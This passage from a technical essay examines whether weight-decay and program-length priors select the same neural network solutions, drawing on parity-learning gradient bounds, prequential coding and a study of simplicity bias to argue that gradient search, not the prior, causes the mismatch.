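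The theorem implies that the best solution under weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, can compress data about as well as the best one under a prior that rewards short programs. This requires the right penalty strength and a search that finds the best solution. Musat doubts that the match extends to the whole posterior under common priors such as a bell curve. The smallest network that computes a function determines the function's minimum norm, but the function's posterior probability also depends on how many other weight settings compute it.

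### Does rewarding short programs remove the mismatch?

For an ideal learner, a program-based prior removes much of the mismatch between program length and the share of weights. It gives large shares to functions with short programs, provided the architecture can run those programs. A smooth prior that is positive near a solution does not change λ, only the constant in the volume law. If the prior has narrow peaks, λ therefore matters again once there is enough data to require precision in the weights finer than the width of the peaks. λ stops mattering altogether only if the weights are restricted to a fixed set of values, as in Musat's networks.

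For networks trained by gradient descent, the evidence suggests that the mismatch arises in the search for a solution. In Shaw and colleagues' parity test, the correct solution has a short description and scores better on the objective, but training ends at a solution whose description is thousands of times longer.

There is a more general reason to expect this when the labels are the parity of an unknown subset of bits. A penalty on the weights does not depend on the labels, so its gradient is the same whichever subset produced them. All information about the subset must therefore come from the gradient of the data loss, and the bound proved by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues still applies to that gradient. No prior can make the gradient more informative about the subset at a given setting of the weights, although a prior could lead training to settings where the gradient is more informative.

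A code can take the search into account if the receiver has the training procedure as well as the architecture. In a prequential code, sender and receiver train identical networks as the labels arrive, and each label is encoded using the current network's predicted probabilities. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that Blier and Ollivier compressed data and network together in this way, but says that the length of the network's own description remained unclear. A short program shortens this code only if training finds it. If the network makes no progress on a parity, for example, every label still takes about one bit.

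On other problems, training may follow description length quite closely. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) compares trained networks with an ideal compressor on tasks where several input features predict the answer. As the training set grows, the compressor switches abruptly from one feature to another. The networks also change which feature they mainly rely on, and they do so at the same dataset sizes, but gradually.
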